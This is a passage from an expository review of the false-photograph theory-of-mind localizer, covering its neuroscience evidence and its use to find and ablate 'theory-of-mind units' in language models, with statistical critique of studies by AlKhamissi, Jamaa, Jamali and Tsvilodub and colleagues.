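This is a serious problem for the contrast on its own. The best reply comes from experiments that don't use photograph stories. In Saxe and Powell's pilot test, stories about thoughts and stories about appearance both took 9.8 seconds to read, yet the temporoparietal junction responded very differently to them. Reading time is only a rough measure of memory load, but to explain this result by memory load, one would have to claim that Joe's hair is harder to keep in mind than Nicky's reasoning about flights. Memory load may still account for part of the difference between beliefs and photographs, but we can't tell how much by studying those two conditions alone.

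### Attention in the same area

The right temporoparietal junction also plays a part in attention, becoming active when something unexpected makes a person look or listen elsewhere, even if no other mind is involved. Mitchell argued from this in *Activity in Right Temporo-Parietal Junction is Not Selective for Theory-of-Mind* that the region serves some process that attention and theory-of-mind tasks both need.

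Saxe and Kanwisher had already considered two explanations for the overlap. Other people's thoughts might be one of the things that draw attention, or two neighbouring areas might do different jobs. Triantafyllou, Brown and colleagues support the second explanation in *Distinct regions of right temporo-parietal junction are selective for theory of mind*. They report distinct regions for theory of mind and for attention captured by an outside event, so close together that averaging across people could easily blur them into one. This result counters the claim that the areas are the same, but it doesn't settle what the theory-of-mind area computes.

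### False signs and true beliefs

A false belief conflicts with the reader's own view of the present, but an outdated photograph does not. *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks* describes this conflict as a difference in perspective. The contrast might therefore find regions that handle such conflicts, whether or not a mind is involved. A meta-analysis by Schurz and colleagues, which included 15 comparisons of beliefs with photographs, adds to this suspicion. It found that reasoning about beliefs activates some of the same areas as visual perspective taking, the ability to work out what someone else can see.

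Markus Aichhorn and colleagues, who wrote the stories about Julia and the van, tested this idea by also scanning people as they read about misleading signs. The left temporoparietal junction responded about equally to misleading signs and false beliefs, while the right was more sensitive to beliefs. Saxe and Young (2011) likewise link the left temporoparietal junction to thinking about representations in general and the right to thinking about mental ones. The objection therefore largely holds for the left side. A researcher who used only photographs as a control could not detect this, because both sides respond more to beliefs than to photographs.

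The response also does not depend on a belief being false. Nicky was right about his sister's flight, and Jane's detour involved no mistake. The region on the right side therefore probably does not simply detect a mismatch between a description and the facts. The response also does not show whether a reader has worked out that a character is wrong, which is what the Sally story tests.

### Magnetic stimulation and brain damage

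Unlike imaging, transcranial magnetic stimulation briefly disturbs the cortex, using a coil held against the head. In an earlier review, Saxe notes that magnetic stimulation and studies of brain damage point to the same regions as imaging, which supports the view that these regions contribute to theory of mind. To find out whether they serve only theory of mind, researchers have to test a second, closely matched ability in the same people.

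In *Testing the domain-specificity of a theory of mind deficit in brain-injured patients*, Apperly, Samson and colleagues (2007) gave 11 patients both false-belief and false-photograph tasks. Many of the patients had trouble with language, so the researchers used videos instead of stories. The patient has to find an object hidden in one of two identical boxes. In the belief version, a woman looks inside both boxes and leaves the room. A man swaps the boxes. The woman comes back and puts a marker on the box where she thinks the object is, and the patient has to realise that it is in the other one. In the photograph version, the woman takes a Polaroid picture of the open boxes before the man swaps them, and the patient then sees the picture.

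The patient does not know where the object is until they finish reasoning, so they have no known answer to suppress. The researchers also included control trials with similar demands, such as remembering the swap and choosing a box other than the marked one.

Three of the patients had damage at the left temporoparietal junction, and earlier tests had suggested that their difficulty was fairly specific to beliefs. If so, they should have passed the false-photograph task. Instead, the patients who were selectively impaired on false beliefs were also impaired on false photographs, and those who could reason about false beliefs could also reason about false photographs. Some failed both tasks but did well on the control trials. Apperly and colleagues discuss whether such patients have lost an ability to reason about representations, mental or not.

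The result fits the evidence from false signs, which also suggests that the left temporoparietal junction deals with representations in general. It is harder to reconcile with a simple reading of the photograph contrast, because this region responds much more to beliefs than to photographs in healthy readers, yet patients with damage there had trouble with both.

The tasks may explain part of this. In the scanner, a reader often only has to report what an old picture shows, while Apperly's patients had to correct for the swap to work out where the object was now. The damage may also have affected more than one mechanism, but 11 patients are too few to be sure. The three critical patients had damage on the left, so their results are little help in understanding the right side, where the imaging evidence for a specific response is stronger. Still, the study is a reason not to use the size of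 a region's response to predict what would be lost if the region were damaged, since a region can be more active for one task and be needed for another.

### What the localizer is validated for

Researchers have good evidence that the test finds the same regions consistently. Jacoby and colleagues compared it with a test that uses stories about emotional suffering and physical pain, and measured how many of the voxels that responded reliably from one run to the next did so in both tests. The overlap was 90% in the right temporoparietal junction, 72% in the left, and 59% in the region with the least overlap. Within most regions, though, the detailed pattern of activity differed reliably between the tests, perhaps because one uses photographs as its control and the other uses physical pain.

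Jacoby and colleagues describe the ideal localizer as "a robust but blunt instrument". The regions it finds almost certainly contain several groups of cells with different functions. These regions also resemble the default network, a set of regions linked to inward thought and rumination, but more detailed scans of individuals have begun to separate them from it. *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs* combines the photograph contrast with the contrast between emotional and physical pain to distinguish one part of the default network from another.

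The strength of a person's response is not an established measure of ability, as the autistic adults in Dufour's sample show. It also does not seem to measure a general tendency to attribute minds to things. Hortensius, Kent and colleagues (2021) used the Pixar film as a localizer with 108 adults in *Exploring the relationship between anthropomorphism and theory‐of‐mind in brain and behaviour*, and asked them to what extent animals, machines and natural things have minds. People who attributed more mind to such things did not show consistently higher activity in the network.

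Neuroscientists use the localizer as a first step. It takes about nine minutes to find a region in most adults, and they then run other experiments to learn what that region does. Those experiments, which used stories about hunger, appearance and misleading signs, provided the evidence that the right temporoparietal junction responds to thoughts in particular. The photograph contrast alone could not have shown this.

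## How the contrast is applied to a language model

To run the localizer on a language model, researchers put the model in the place of the person and its units in the place of voxels. AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted the test, using ten belief stories and ten photograph stories from brain imaging. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* follows the same steps:

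1. Give the model one story at a time, together with the statement to judge.
2. Record the value of every unit at every token.
3. Average each unit's values over all the tokens, which leaves one number per unit for each story.
4. For each unit, compare the ten numbers for belief stories with the ten for photograph stories by computing a statistic called Welch's t.
5. Rank all the units by t and keep the highest 1%.
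6. Set those units to zero.
7. Ask the altered model new questions about people's beliefs, and compare its score with the intact model's.

The questions in the last step come from a separate collection of stories, so researchers don't test units on the same material they used to choose them. Saxe and colleagues criticised using the same material for both in brain imaging.

In AlKhamissi and colleagues' version, each prompt opens with the instructions that people receive in the scanner, including which button to press for "true". The story, the statement, the two options and the correct answer follow. Because the prompt contains the answer, a unit can qualify even if the model would have misjudged the statement. All twenty prompts begin with the same instructions, so the units respond to them identically each time. Including the instructions in the average mostly shrinks the difference between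 the two sets.

### Welch's t for one unit

For each unit, let $\bar{B}$ be its average over the belief stories and $\bar{P}$ its average over the photograph stories. Then

$$t = \frac{\bar{B} - \bar{P}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_B^2}{n_B} + \dfrac{s_P^2}{n_P}}}$$

where $n_B$ and $n_P$ are the numbers of stories, and $s_B$ and $s_P$ are the standard deviations, which measure how much the unit varies from story to story within each set. The top of the fraction is the difference between the two averages. The bottom estimates how much that difference would vary by chance, given how many stories there are and how much the unit varies between them.

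Suppose an invented unit averages 0.62 over ten belief stories, with a standard deviation of 0.20, and 0.41 over ten photograph stories, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Its t is

$$t = \frac{0.62 - 0.41}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.20^2}{10} + \dfrac{0.15^2}{10}}} = \frac{0.21}{0.079} \approx 2.66$$

If the unit varied much more from story to story, with a standard deviation of 1 in both sets, the same difference of 0.21 would give a t of only 0.47.

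A high t means that a difference is consistent, but not necessarily large or useful. A unit whose averages are 0.01 apart, with standard deviations of 0.005, has a t of about 4.5. It would rank far above the first unit, even though a difference of 0.01 may have no effect on later parts of the model. Other methods avoid this problem by choosing parts of a model by their effect on its answer.

### How noise can fill the top 1%

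Llama-3-8B has 131,072 units in its 32 blocks, and 1% of them is 1,310. Across the ten models AlKhamissi and colleagues tested for theory of mind, 1% ranged from 737 to 2,048 units.

The ranking always selects 1,310 units, even if none of the model's units respond to beliefs. Suppose that no unit distinguishes the two kinds of story, and that each unit's twenty numbers are independent random draws from the same bell curve. With ten stories in each set, about one unit in a hundred will have a t of 2.55 or higher. In a model with 131,072 units, that is about 1,310, the number the researchers keep. The invented unit, with a t of 2.66, would therefore qualify in a model where every difference was due to chance. The highest t in such a model would probably be around 6, which would look like overwhelming evidence to anyone who had tested only that unit.

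This calculation assumes that the units are independent, but they aren't. Each block adds to the vector it receives, so a chance difference in one coordinate of block 12 usually persists in the same coordinate of block 13. On average, 1% of the units would still pass 2.55 by chance, but the share could be much higher or lower for any particular set of twenty stories. A cut-off somewhat above 2.55 in a real model is therefore weak evidence that its top units reflect more than noise.

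AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the units chosen with the belief and photograph stories were scattered across the blocks, while the units for language and for arithmetic were more clustered. They suggest that this might be because there were few stories. Noise would produce scattered units, but so could a real ability that is spread through the model.

More stories make it easier to separate a real difference from noise. If the invented unit kept the same averages and standard deviations over 100 stories of each kind, its t would rise from 2.66 to 8.4, while the level that 1% of units reach by chance would fall slightly, to about 2.35. In brain imaging, ten stories of each kind are enough partly because researchers look for clusters of neighbouring voxels in places where other people's brains also respond. A model's coordinates have no neighbours in that sense, and they don't correspond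 to coordinates in other models that could serve as a check.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Researchers can also keep only the units whose difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Psychologists usually require a probability below 5%, but about 6,550 of 131,072 units would meet that standard even if none had a real difference.

In 2009, neuroscientists demonstrated this problem by putting a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of voxels tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the mistake in a version of BERT, an early transformer, that had random weights and so had learned nothing. When this model was given 300 sentences from film reviews, the activity of some components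 still correlated, at the 5% significance level, with whether a review was positive or negative.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 131,072 units, the required probability becomes about 0.0000004, and a unit tested with ten stories of each kind would need a t of about 7.4 to pass. The correction makes even one false positive unlikely, but it would also exclude many units with a real difference.

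The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It allows some false positives but limits their expected share of the units that pass. With a limit of 5%, if 400 units passed, we would expect no more than about 20 to be false positives. AlKhamissi and colleagues used a correction of this kind to measure how selective each block was for language, but they chose the units to remove by rank alone.

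Correcting for multiple comparisons would have removed the false results for the salmon and for BERT's individual components. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that other false results survive this correction, because an untrained network can show effects much larger than chance. Random weights still turn different words into different numbers, and the belief stories mention more people while the photograph stories mention more documents, so an untrained model could have units that reliably tell the two sets apart. Researchers can check for this by running the localizer on a copy of the model with random weights. If the copy has units with equally high values of t, those values are not evidence that the model learned anything about minds.

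Another check is to shuffle the labels. The researcher labels ten of the twenty stories "belief" at random, recalculates every unit's t from the recorded values and notes the cut-off for the top 1%. Shuffling preserves the correlations between units, so it gives a more realistic estimate of chance results than the calculation that assumes independent units. If the labels made no difference, the real ones would give a higher cut-off than all of 20 random shuffles only 1 time in 21, or just under 5%. A high cut-off could still come from differences in wording between the two sets of stories, because shuffling removes those differences too.

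### Testing on held-out stories

A more direct test is whether the chosen units respond the same way to stories that weren't used to choose them. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, could do this because they used GPT-5 to write 100 new stories of each type. They chose units with 90% of the stories, then tested whether those units also distinguished the two types in the remaining 10%. They did this ten times, holding out a different tenth each time.

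The main set compared stories about false beliefs and wishes with several kinds of control story, including ones about outdated photographs. The difference reappeared in at least eight of the ten rounds, and in five to seven with a stricter selection method. This is good evidence that most of the selections were not pure noise. With only ten stories of each kind, holding out a tenth would leave one story of each kind for testing.

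Success on held-out stories does not show what the units respond to. A unit that responded only to names would also pass, because the new belief stories also include people.

### Choices that change which units are found

Researchers who use the same general method can still select different units from the same model. The table compares two versions.

| Choice | AlKhamissi and colleagues | Tsvilodub and colleagues | Why it matters |
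|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 10 of each kind | 100 of each type | Few stories let in more noise |
| Tokens | Average over the whole prompt | Only the last token before the answer | Averaging lets many small responses to single words add up |
| Direction | Positive t | Absolute t | Absolute t also admits units with higher values for photographs |
| Number kept | Highest 1% | Units that pass a corrected threshold, up to 1% | A fixed share finds units even in noise |

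Averaging over tokens can hide when a unit responds. For example, in a 120-token prompt, a unit might have a value of 6 at the one token where the reader could work out that the Garcias missed the end of the game, and zero everywhere else. Its average is 0.05. Another unit with a value of 0.5 at each of twelve words about people, and zero elsewhere, has the same average. The first unit might be doing something like theory of mind, while the second might only detect that the text is about people.

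Reading only the last token avoids adding up these responses. Tsvilodub and colleagues end the prompt partway through a sentence, for example "Tom will first look for his keys in the", so that the model's next word is its answer. The responses at that token should reflect whatever parts of the story the answer depends on. But they also reflect what kind of word should come next. One of the photograph prompts ends with "Route 9 departs", which should be followed by "earlier" or "later" instead of a place. If the belief prompts call for places more often, some units could differ for that reason alone. AlKhamissi and colleagues read the last token in their language test but averaged over tokens in their theory-of-mind test, so their two sets of units differ in how responses were measured as well as in subject matter.

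Brains and models differ in a way that affects whether to select units by positive or absolute t. A voxel with a lower signal during belief stories is less active, whereas a model's unit can have a negative value, and a change from 0 to −0.5 can carry as much information as a change from 0 to 0.5. Selecting only positive values of t would miss a unit that encodes something about beliefs by decreasing. Using absolute t would include that unit, but it would also include units that respond to words about photographs and maps, and the two kinds cannot be distinguished by their t-values. In pure noise, about half of the units selected by absolute t would have higher values for photograph stories.

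Negative values also complicate the removal of units. If a unit averages −0.1 for belief stories and −0.5 for photograph stories, its t is positive and it may be among the top 1%. Setting it to zero moves it towards its usual value for belief stories and away from its usual value for photograph stories, which is hardly the same as silencing a response to beliefs.

Selecting a fixed share of units makes removals easy to compare, because every set from the same model is the same size. But nothing about theory of mind suggests that it takes up 1% of a model, and AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that the true number may be different. A threshold can select no units, which is an advantage when there is nothing to find. However, the selection depends on the number of stories, since with enough of them even trivial differences pass the threshold. Tsvilodub and colleagues use a threshold and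 cap the result at 1%, and they describe this size as a choice that future work should vary.

Both groups measure the outputs of whole blocks. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* does too, but suggests that social reasoning may depend on steps inside a block that its output does not reveal. A researcher could instead measure the neurons of the feed-forward layers, or the attention heads. The choice also affects what removing a unit does. Zeroing a neuron cancels that neuron's contribution, while zeroing a coordinate of a block's output erases everything earlier blocks have added to it. A model with no theory-of-mind units in its block outputs may therefore still have them among its attention heads.

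### An earlier contrast between true and false beliefs

Before anyone used the photograph stories on language models, *Unveiling theory of mind in large language models* (Jamali, Williams and Cai, 2023) compared stories about false beliefs with stories about true ones. The researchers had already used this contrast to study single neurons in the human medial prefrontal cortex, where 49 of 212 neurons (23%) fired differently for the two kinds of story.

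Jamali and colleagues gave similar material, 76 trials in matched pairs, to versions of four open models (Falcon, LLaMA, Pythia and GPT-2). In one pair, Ned and a companion photograph an apple on a tree. In the false-belief version, Ned leaves and does not know that the wind blows the apple down. In the true-belief version, he sees it fall. Both versions end with the question of where Ned believes the apple is. The researchers averaged each unit's value over the words of the question. These words were identical within a pair, so any difference had to come from the story before them. They then tested each unit for a difference in either direction, using a rank-based test at the 5% significance level.

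In the largest Falcon model, 6.3% of units passed in the block with the most responsive units. The average was 3.9% for models with at least 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and 0.6% for smaller models, which mostly failed the false-belief questions.

The 5% of units expected to pass by chance is probably too high a baseline for the observed 3.9%. The two stories in a pair share most of their wording, and a test that ignores the pairing usually gives fewer than 5% false positives on such data. The researchers' control provides a better baseline. They scrambled the words of each story and left the question intact. In the larger models, significantly fewer units passed with scrambled stories, so word order made a difference.

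Jamali and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell from all the units in a block whether a story involved a true or a false belief. It was right 75% of the time for the larger models. When the words were scrambled, its accuracy averaged 55% across all the models. This shows that the units contain the information, but the researchers did not remove any units to test whether the model uses it to answer.

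Unlike the photograph stories, this contrast has the same people, objects and topics on both sides, which is an important advantage. The first of its two weaknesses is that both sides involve beliefs. A unit that represented what Ned thinks, whether or not he was right, could respond equally to both stories and so never be selected. Saxe and Kanwisher made the same point about early brain studies.

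The other weakness is that a false-belief story contains a mismatch that the true-belief story lacks. In one false-belief story, Charles leaves his wallet on a counter and it falls to the floor. In the matching true-belief story, nobody touches the wallet. A unit that recorded whether the wallet had moved would distinguish the two without representing anything about Charles. In another pair, a jewellery box contains fish in one version and jewellery in the other, so a unit could respond to the odd contents. The story about Ned is better, since the apple falls in both versions, but "is unaware" appears only in one and "see" only in the other. Scrambling the words doesn't show which of these differences matters, because it removes the account of the wallet's movements along with the account of what Charles knows.

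The true-belief stories control only for the presence of people, and the photograph stories control only for a mismatch between a representation and reality. If a unit responded more to false beliefs than to either control, its response would be harder to attribute to one of these features alone, though it might still be responding to some combination of a person and a change.

### Which units to compare them with

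Studies have used three kinds of comparison set to judge how much removing the top 1,310 units harms the model, and each kind rules out a different explanation.

Removing **random units** shows how much damage comes from losing that many units of any kind. One random set might include an important unit by chance, so researchers draw several. AlKhamissi and colleagues drew three sets from the units outside the top 1%, while *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* draws 15 from the whole model. A random set is spread almost evenly, with about 41 units in each of 32 blocks. The selected units may be concentrated in a few blocks, as they were in the middle and later blocks for Tsvilodub and colleagues' belief stories. Removing many units from one important block could do more harm, whatever those units respond to. Drawing the random units from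 the same blocks, in the same numbers, would rule out this explanation.

Studies use the **least selective units** to test whether responding to the contrast makes a unit important, but they define these units in two ways. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* takes the units with the lowest t and describes them as the least activated. The lowest t values are the most negative, so these units distinguish the stories strongly, with higher activations for false-photograph stories. Comparing them with the top units tests whether the direction of the response matters. Tsvilodub and colleagues take the units with t closest to zero, which better tests whether a unit's response to the contrast matters at all.

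Units with t near zero may still affect the model's answers. A mechanism that the model uses equally for beliefs and photographs could end up in this comparison set, and removing it could damage answers about beliefs as much as removing the top units. This would look like a failure of the localizer, but the cause would be that the model solves both problems in the same way.

**Units from another localizer** test whether the damage is specific to the ability that the stories are meant to isolate. Any contrast might pick out units important for many tasks, and comparing them with a random set would not reveal this. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* takes its comparison units from the localizer for the multiple-demand network, a set of brain regions that work harder as almost any task gets harder. AlKhamissi and colleagues had adapted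 this localizer for models by contrasting hard sums (numbers between 100 and 200) with easy ones (numbers up to 20). If the units found with the belief stories are specific to social reasoning, removing them should harm answers about beliefs more than removing the arithmetic units does.

The comparison is not quite even, because the arithmetic test has 100 problems of each kind and the belief test has only ten stories. For that reason alone, the selection of arithmetic units should be less noisy. If the arithmetic units mattered more, a researcher would need to repeat the comparison with equal numbers of items before concluding that models have no separate units for social reasoning.

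## Removing the units found with the original twenty stories

AlKhamissi and colleagues removed units from language models in two experiments, one using units chosen with the language localizer and the other using units chosen with the belief and photograph stories. They compared both with random removals of the same size. The language experiment worked in every model, so it is a useful benchmark for the theory-of-mind experiment.

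### How clear the language result was

The researchers located language units in 18 models and removed them from ten. They tested those ten on SyntaxGym and BLiMP, which test grammar, and on GLUE, which tests understanding more broadly. Averaged over the ten models and three benchmarks, the intact models scored 73.3%. Removing the 1% of units most selective for language lowered this to 44.8%, while removing random units lowered it only to 70.9%. All ten models did worse without their language units than without random ones, and the smallest gap was 11 points. Removing the most selective 0.125% lowered the average to 61.0%, while removing as many random units lowered it only to 73.0%.

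The only evidence for theory-of-mind units comes from the removal experiment, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested the language units in two other ways. Like the brain's language network, these units responded more to ordinary sentences than to scrambled sentences, sentences with invented words, arithmetic or computer code. Small sets of language units also predicted activity in people's language networks better than random sets did, although this advantage was no longer reliable once the sets contained 1% of a model's units.

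### The ToMi stories

That experiment used ToMi, a set of short stories modelled on the Sally story. To generate them, a program by Matthew Le and colleagues picks characters, an object and containers from lists and fits them into a few types of sentence. In one story, Noah and Nathan are in a garden where a banana is in a basket. Nathan leaves, and Noah moves the banana to a suitcase. The question for the model is where Nathan will look for the banana. The program also inserts irrelevant sentences, such as one about Evelyn liking a pumpkin.

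Nathan missed the move, so the right answer is the basket. In a true-belief story the character is there when the object moves. Carter, for example, is still in the cellar when Elizabeth moves the slippers from a crate to a container, so he will look in the container.

AlKhamissi and colleagues used a version of ToMi that Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) prepared for *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*. Sap and colleagues had noticed that the program sometimes gave the object's real location as the correct answer to a false-belief question, and removed those items. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023) points out that the stories can also leave it unclear where a container is, which makes a question harder for reasons unrelated to theory of mind.

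The removal experiment used 620 questions about where a character will look for an object. The character has a false belief in 231 of them and a true belief in 389. The experiment left out the collection's questions about what one character thinks another believes, and its factual questions about where the object was at first or is now. For each question, the researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each of the two possible answers and counted the more probable one as its choice.

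### Results for the ten models

The theory-of-mind experiment used ten models trained to follow instructions, the largest with 13 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly when intact, after removal of the 1% of units with the highest t for belief stories ("selective"), and after removal of an equal number of random units. The random scores are averages over three sets of units.

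| Model | False belief: intact | Selective removed | Random removed | True belief: intact | Selective removed | Random removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 68.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 79.2 | 64.1 | 69.6 | 65.8 | 62.0 | 68.5 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 78.8 | 62.8 | 72.9 | 65.6 | 66.1 | 63.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 63.6 | 49.4 | 59.9 | 68.4 | 69.9 | 58.0 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 50.7 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 86.4 | 98.5 | 96.9 |
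| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.8 | 93.5 | 92.4 | 41.7 | 44.7 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81.8 | 77.1 | 46.9 | 59.4 | 56.6 | 60.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.8 | 20.8 | 32.5 | 79.7 | 80.0 | 68.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0 | 9.5 | 16.9 | 92.8 | 91.8 | 85.5 |
| Falcon-7B | 50.2 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 46.0 | 45.5 | 48.4 |
| **Average** | **61.7** | **50.9** | **53.8** | **68.1** | **69.0** | **66.4** |

AlKhamissi and colleagues report specialised units for theory of mind in four of the ten models. These appear to be the four in the top rows, where removing the selective units lowered the false-belief score by 14 to 16 points and removing random units lowered it by 4 to 10. For example, Llama-3.1-8B answered 187 of the 231 false-belief questions correctly when intact, 149 after its selective units were removed, and an average of 177 after random units were removed instead.

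The other six models don't follow this pattern. Removing selective units and removing random units lowered Phi-3.5-Mini's score by the same amount. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing random units lowered the score far more than removing the selective ones. A single unlucky random set can't explain this, because the score averaged 46.9% over three sets, so at least two of them must have lowered it to about 70% or less.

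One possible reason is that random sets disturb more of the model. If researchers remove a random 1% of the units in each of 32 blocks, they zero about 27% of the vector's coordinates in at least one block. Removing selective units may zero fewer coordinates, because a coordinate that differs between the two kinds of story in one block often still differs in the next.

Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Falcon-7B could hardly have shown a loss of theory of mind in this experiment. Before any units were removed, the average of their false-belief and true-belief scores was between 48% and 52%, and a model that guesses or always gives the same kind of answer would average 50%. Their false-belief scores were lower after the selective units were removed than after random units were, but mainly because removing random units had raised those scores.

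Across all ten models, removing the selective units lowered the average false-belief score by 10.8 points, and removing random units lowered it by 7.9. Nearly three quarters of the drop therefore also occurs when the units are chosen without regard to the belief stories. The average of the false-belief and true-belief scores was 64.9% for the intact models, 60.0% without the selective units and 60.1% without random ones. The two removals also gave similar averages when the three models that performed at chance were left out (64.4% against 64.1%).

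The paper's statistics look more favourable because its summary chart averages the four successful models separately from the other six. If those four were grouped because of their results, a small p-value for them is weaker evidence than it seems. Of all ten models, seven had lower false-belief scores with the selective units removed than with random units removed, two had higher scores and one tied. If the choice of units made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time.

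Removing 2% of the units slightly widened the average gap on false beliefs, to 46.9% against 51.6%. Most of the individual results remained inconsistent. For example, Qwen2.5-3B scored higher on false beliefs with 2% of its units removed by selectivity (87.5%) than it did intact.

The paper describes these results as mixed. EPFL, the researchers' university, was less cautious. Its announcement, *New preprint* (2025), reported that the researchers had found units mirroring the brain's theory-of-mind network.

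### A change in ability or in answering habits?

Each ToMi question offers two answers, the object's original location and its final one. The final location is correct when the character's belief is true, and the original location is correct when the belief is false. A model that starts to prefer the final location will lose points on false-belief questions and gain them on true-belief questions, even if it follows the characters' beliefs as well as before.

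This is clearest in Phi-3.5-Mini. The intact model chose the final location for 450 of the 620 questions. It did so for 573 without its selective units, and for an average of 567 without randomly chosen units. Its score fell to 17.8% on false beliefs and rose to 98.5% on true ones.

Psychologists often separate ability from answering habits with a measure called d-prime. Let $H$ be the share of true-belief questions for which the model chooses the final location, and $F$ the share of false-belief questions for which it does. Then

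$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that can't tell the two kinds of question apart has a d-prime of 0, however strongly it prefers one answer. On the measure's assumptions, a change in preference alone leaves d-prime the same.

Phi-3.5-Mini had a d-prime of about 1.1 when intact, 1.2 without its selective units and 0.9 without random ones. By this measure, the model could still distinguish true-belief from false-belief questions about as well as before, even though its false-belief score had fallen by two thirds.

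However, a loss of theory of mind could produce the same pattern of scores. A three-year-old who ignores Sally's belief and names the marble's real location would also fail false-belief questions and pass true-belief ones. For Phi-3.5-Mini, a change in answering habits is more likely, because random removals had nearly the same effect. Those removals did little other damage. The model's average on the language benchmarks fell only from 77.7% to 76.0%, and its score on a mathematics benchmark rose slightly. On false-belief questions, the model seems to favor one answer only slightly over the other, so many kinds of small disturbance can change which one it gives.

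Undamaged models can also show this habit. Sap and colleagues tested GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on ToMi after showing it 2 to 24 worked examples. With a few examples, it tended to choose the most recent location, which raised its true-belief score and lowered its false-belief score. This tendency weakened with more examples. GPT-3 answered 90–100% of the factual questions correctly, so it could still identify where the objects were.

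The results are harder to interpret for the four models with the best evidence for specialised units. Removing their selective units reduced performance on false-belief questions by an average of 9.6 points more than removing random units did. When true-belief questions count equally, the difference shrinks to 2.9 points, and for Llama-2-13B it reverses. Removing random units harmed performance on both kinds of question in three of the four models, while removing selective units harmed performance almost exclusively on false-belief questions. A shift towards answering with the object's final location, combined with some general damage, could produce this result. A real loss of false-belief reasoning could also produce it, since a model can answer true-belief questions just by naming the object's location.

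The factual questions that the experiment left out could help separate these explanations. "Where was the banana at the beginning?" has the same answer as a false-belief question, the original location, but a model can answer it without considering anyone's thoughts. If removing the selective units also made the model answer these questions with the final location, its answering habits would have changed. If the model failed only on false-belief questions, the case for a loss of theory of mind would be much stronger.

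Mistral-7B currently provides the strongest evidence for specialised units. After the most selective 2% of its units were removed, it scored 40.3% on false beliefs and 72.0% on true ones, compared with 66.7% and 66.5% after random removals. Its d-prime fell from about 1.2 to 0.3, while random removals lowered it only to 0.9. A shift in preference does not explain a difference that large. But this is the most favourable result from ten models, and nobody has shown that the lost ability is specific to beliefs rather than to keeping track of who was in the room.

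### A larger test with more benchmarks

Yassine Jamaa, Satrajit Ghosh and two of the same researchers repeated the experiment with larger models in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They tested 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters, of which 11 were language models and 5 were vision-language models, which also accept images. The vision-language models took only the mathematics tests, so the theory-of-mind results come from the language models, the largest of which has 72 billion parameters.

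The researchers again chose units with the ten belief and ten photograph stories, but they tested the damaged models on three benchmarks:

- **ToMi**, using only its 231 false-belief questions.
- **OpenToM**, with 686 false-belief questions about longer stories. GPT-3.5-Turbo drafted the stories and people revised them, giving the characters personalities and reasons for what they do.
- **FanToM**, with 642 questions about conversations among several people. Characters join and leave, so some of them miss what the others discuss.

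Removing the 1% most selective units (the "top" units) did not do significantly more harm on any of the three than removing random units or the "bottom" units, those at the other end of the ranking. Jamaa and colleagues drew 15 random sets for each model instead of three, so their random baseline is more reliable than the earlier one.

They then removed the units chosen with the arithmetic localizer. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, this lowered the average score more than removing the units chosen with belief stories did. We would expect the opposite if the belief-story units were specialised for social reasoning.

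The bottom units have the lowest t, so they respond much more to the photograph stories than to the false-belief stories. There was no particular reason to expect them to be unimportant, although the harm from removing them surprised the researchers. The same applies to MATH, a collection of school competition problems, where removing the bottom units did significantly more harm than removing the top or random ones. The bottom units in this case responded more to easy sums than to hard ones, and a model may well need them for mathematics.

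The finding that top and random units did not differ is therefore the more informative result, but it does not directly refute the earlier positive results. Of the four models in which AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialised units, the later study retested only Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out Mistral-7B, the strongest case. It also tested for differences across all 11 models together, which would tend to miss an effect that occurs in only a few. Five of the 11 belong to the Qwen2.5 family, and the two Qwen models in the earlier study showed no sign of specialised units.

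Jamaa and colleagues used only false-belief questions, so their results also can't distinguish a loss of ability from a change in answering habits. If removing the arithmetic units made the models more likely to answer with an object's final location, their ToMi scores would fall even if they could follow beliefs as well as before. The larger effect of removing the arithmetic units is evidence against specialised belief units, but it does not show that models use arithmetic units to reason about beliefs.

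### Too few stories?

With only ten stories of each kind, many of the units in the top 1% could be there by chance. If so, removing them would do about as much harm as removing random units, which is roughly what both studies found on average. The language localizer, which worked in every model, used 480 items rather than 20.

Still, the small number of stories probably isn't the whole explanation. The arithmetic localizer used 200 problems, yet AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialised units with it in only three of ten models, compared with four for the belief stories. More items don't help if the contrast picks out units for something other than theory of mind. Jamaa and colleagues suggest adding a second contrast, also from brain imaging, which compares 48 stories about physical or emotional pain with versions in which nobody suffers. Researchers could then keep only the units that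 respond in both tests. Tsvilodub and colleagues addressed the shortage directly by writing many more belief and photograph stories.

### Were the models too small?

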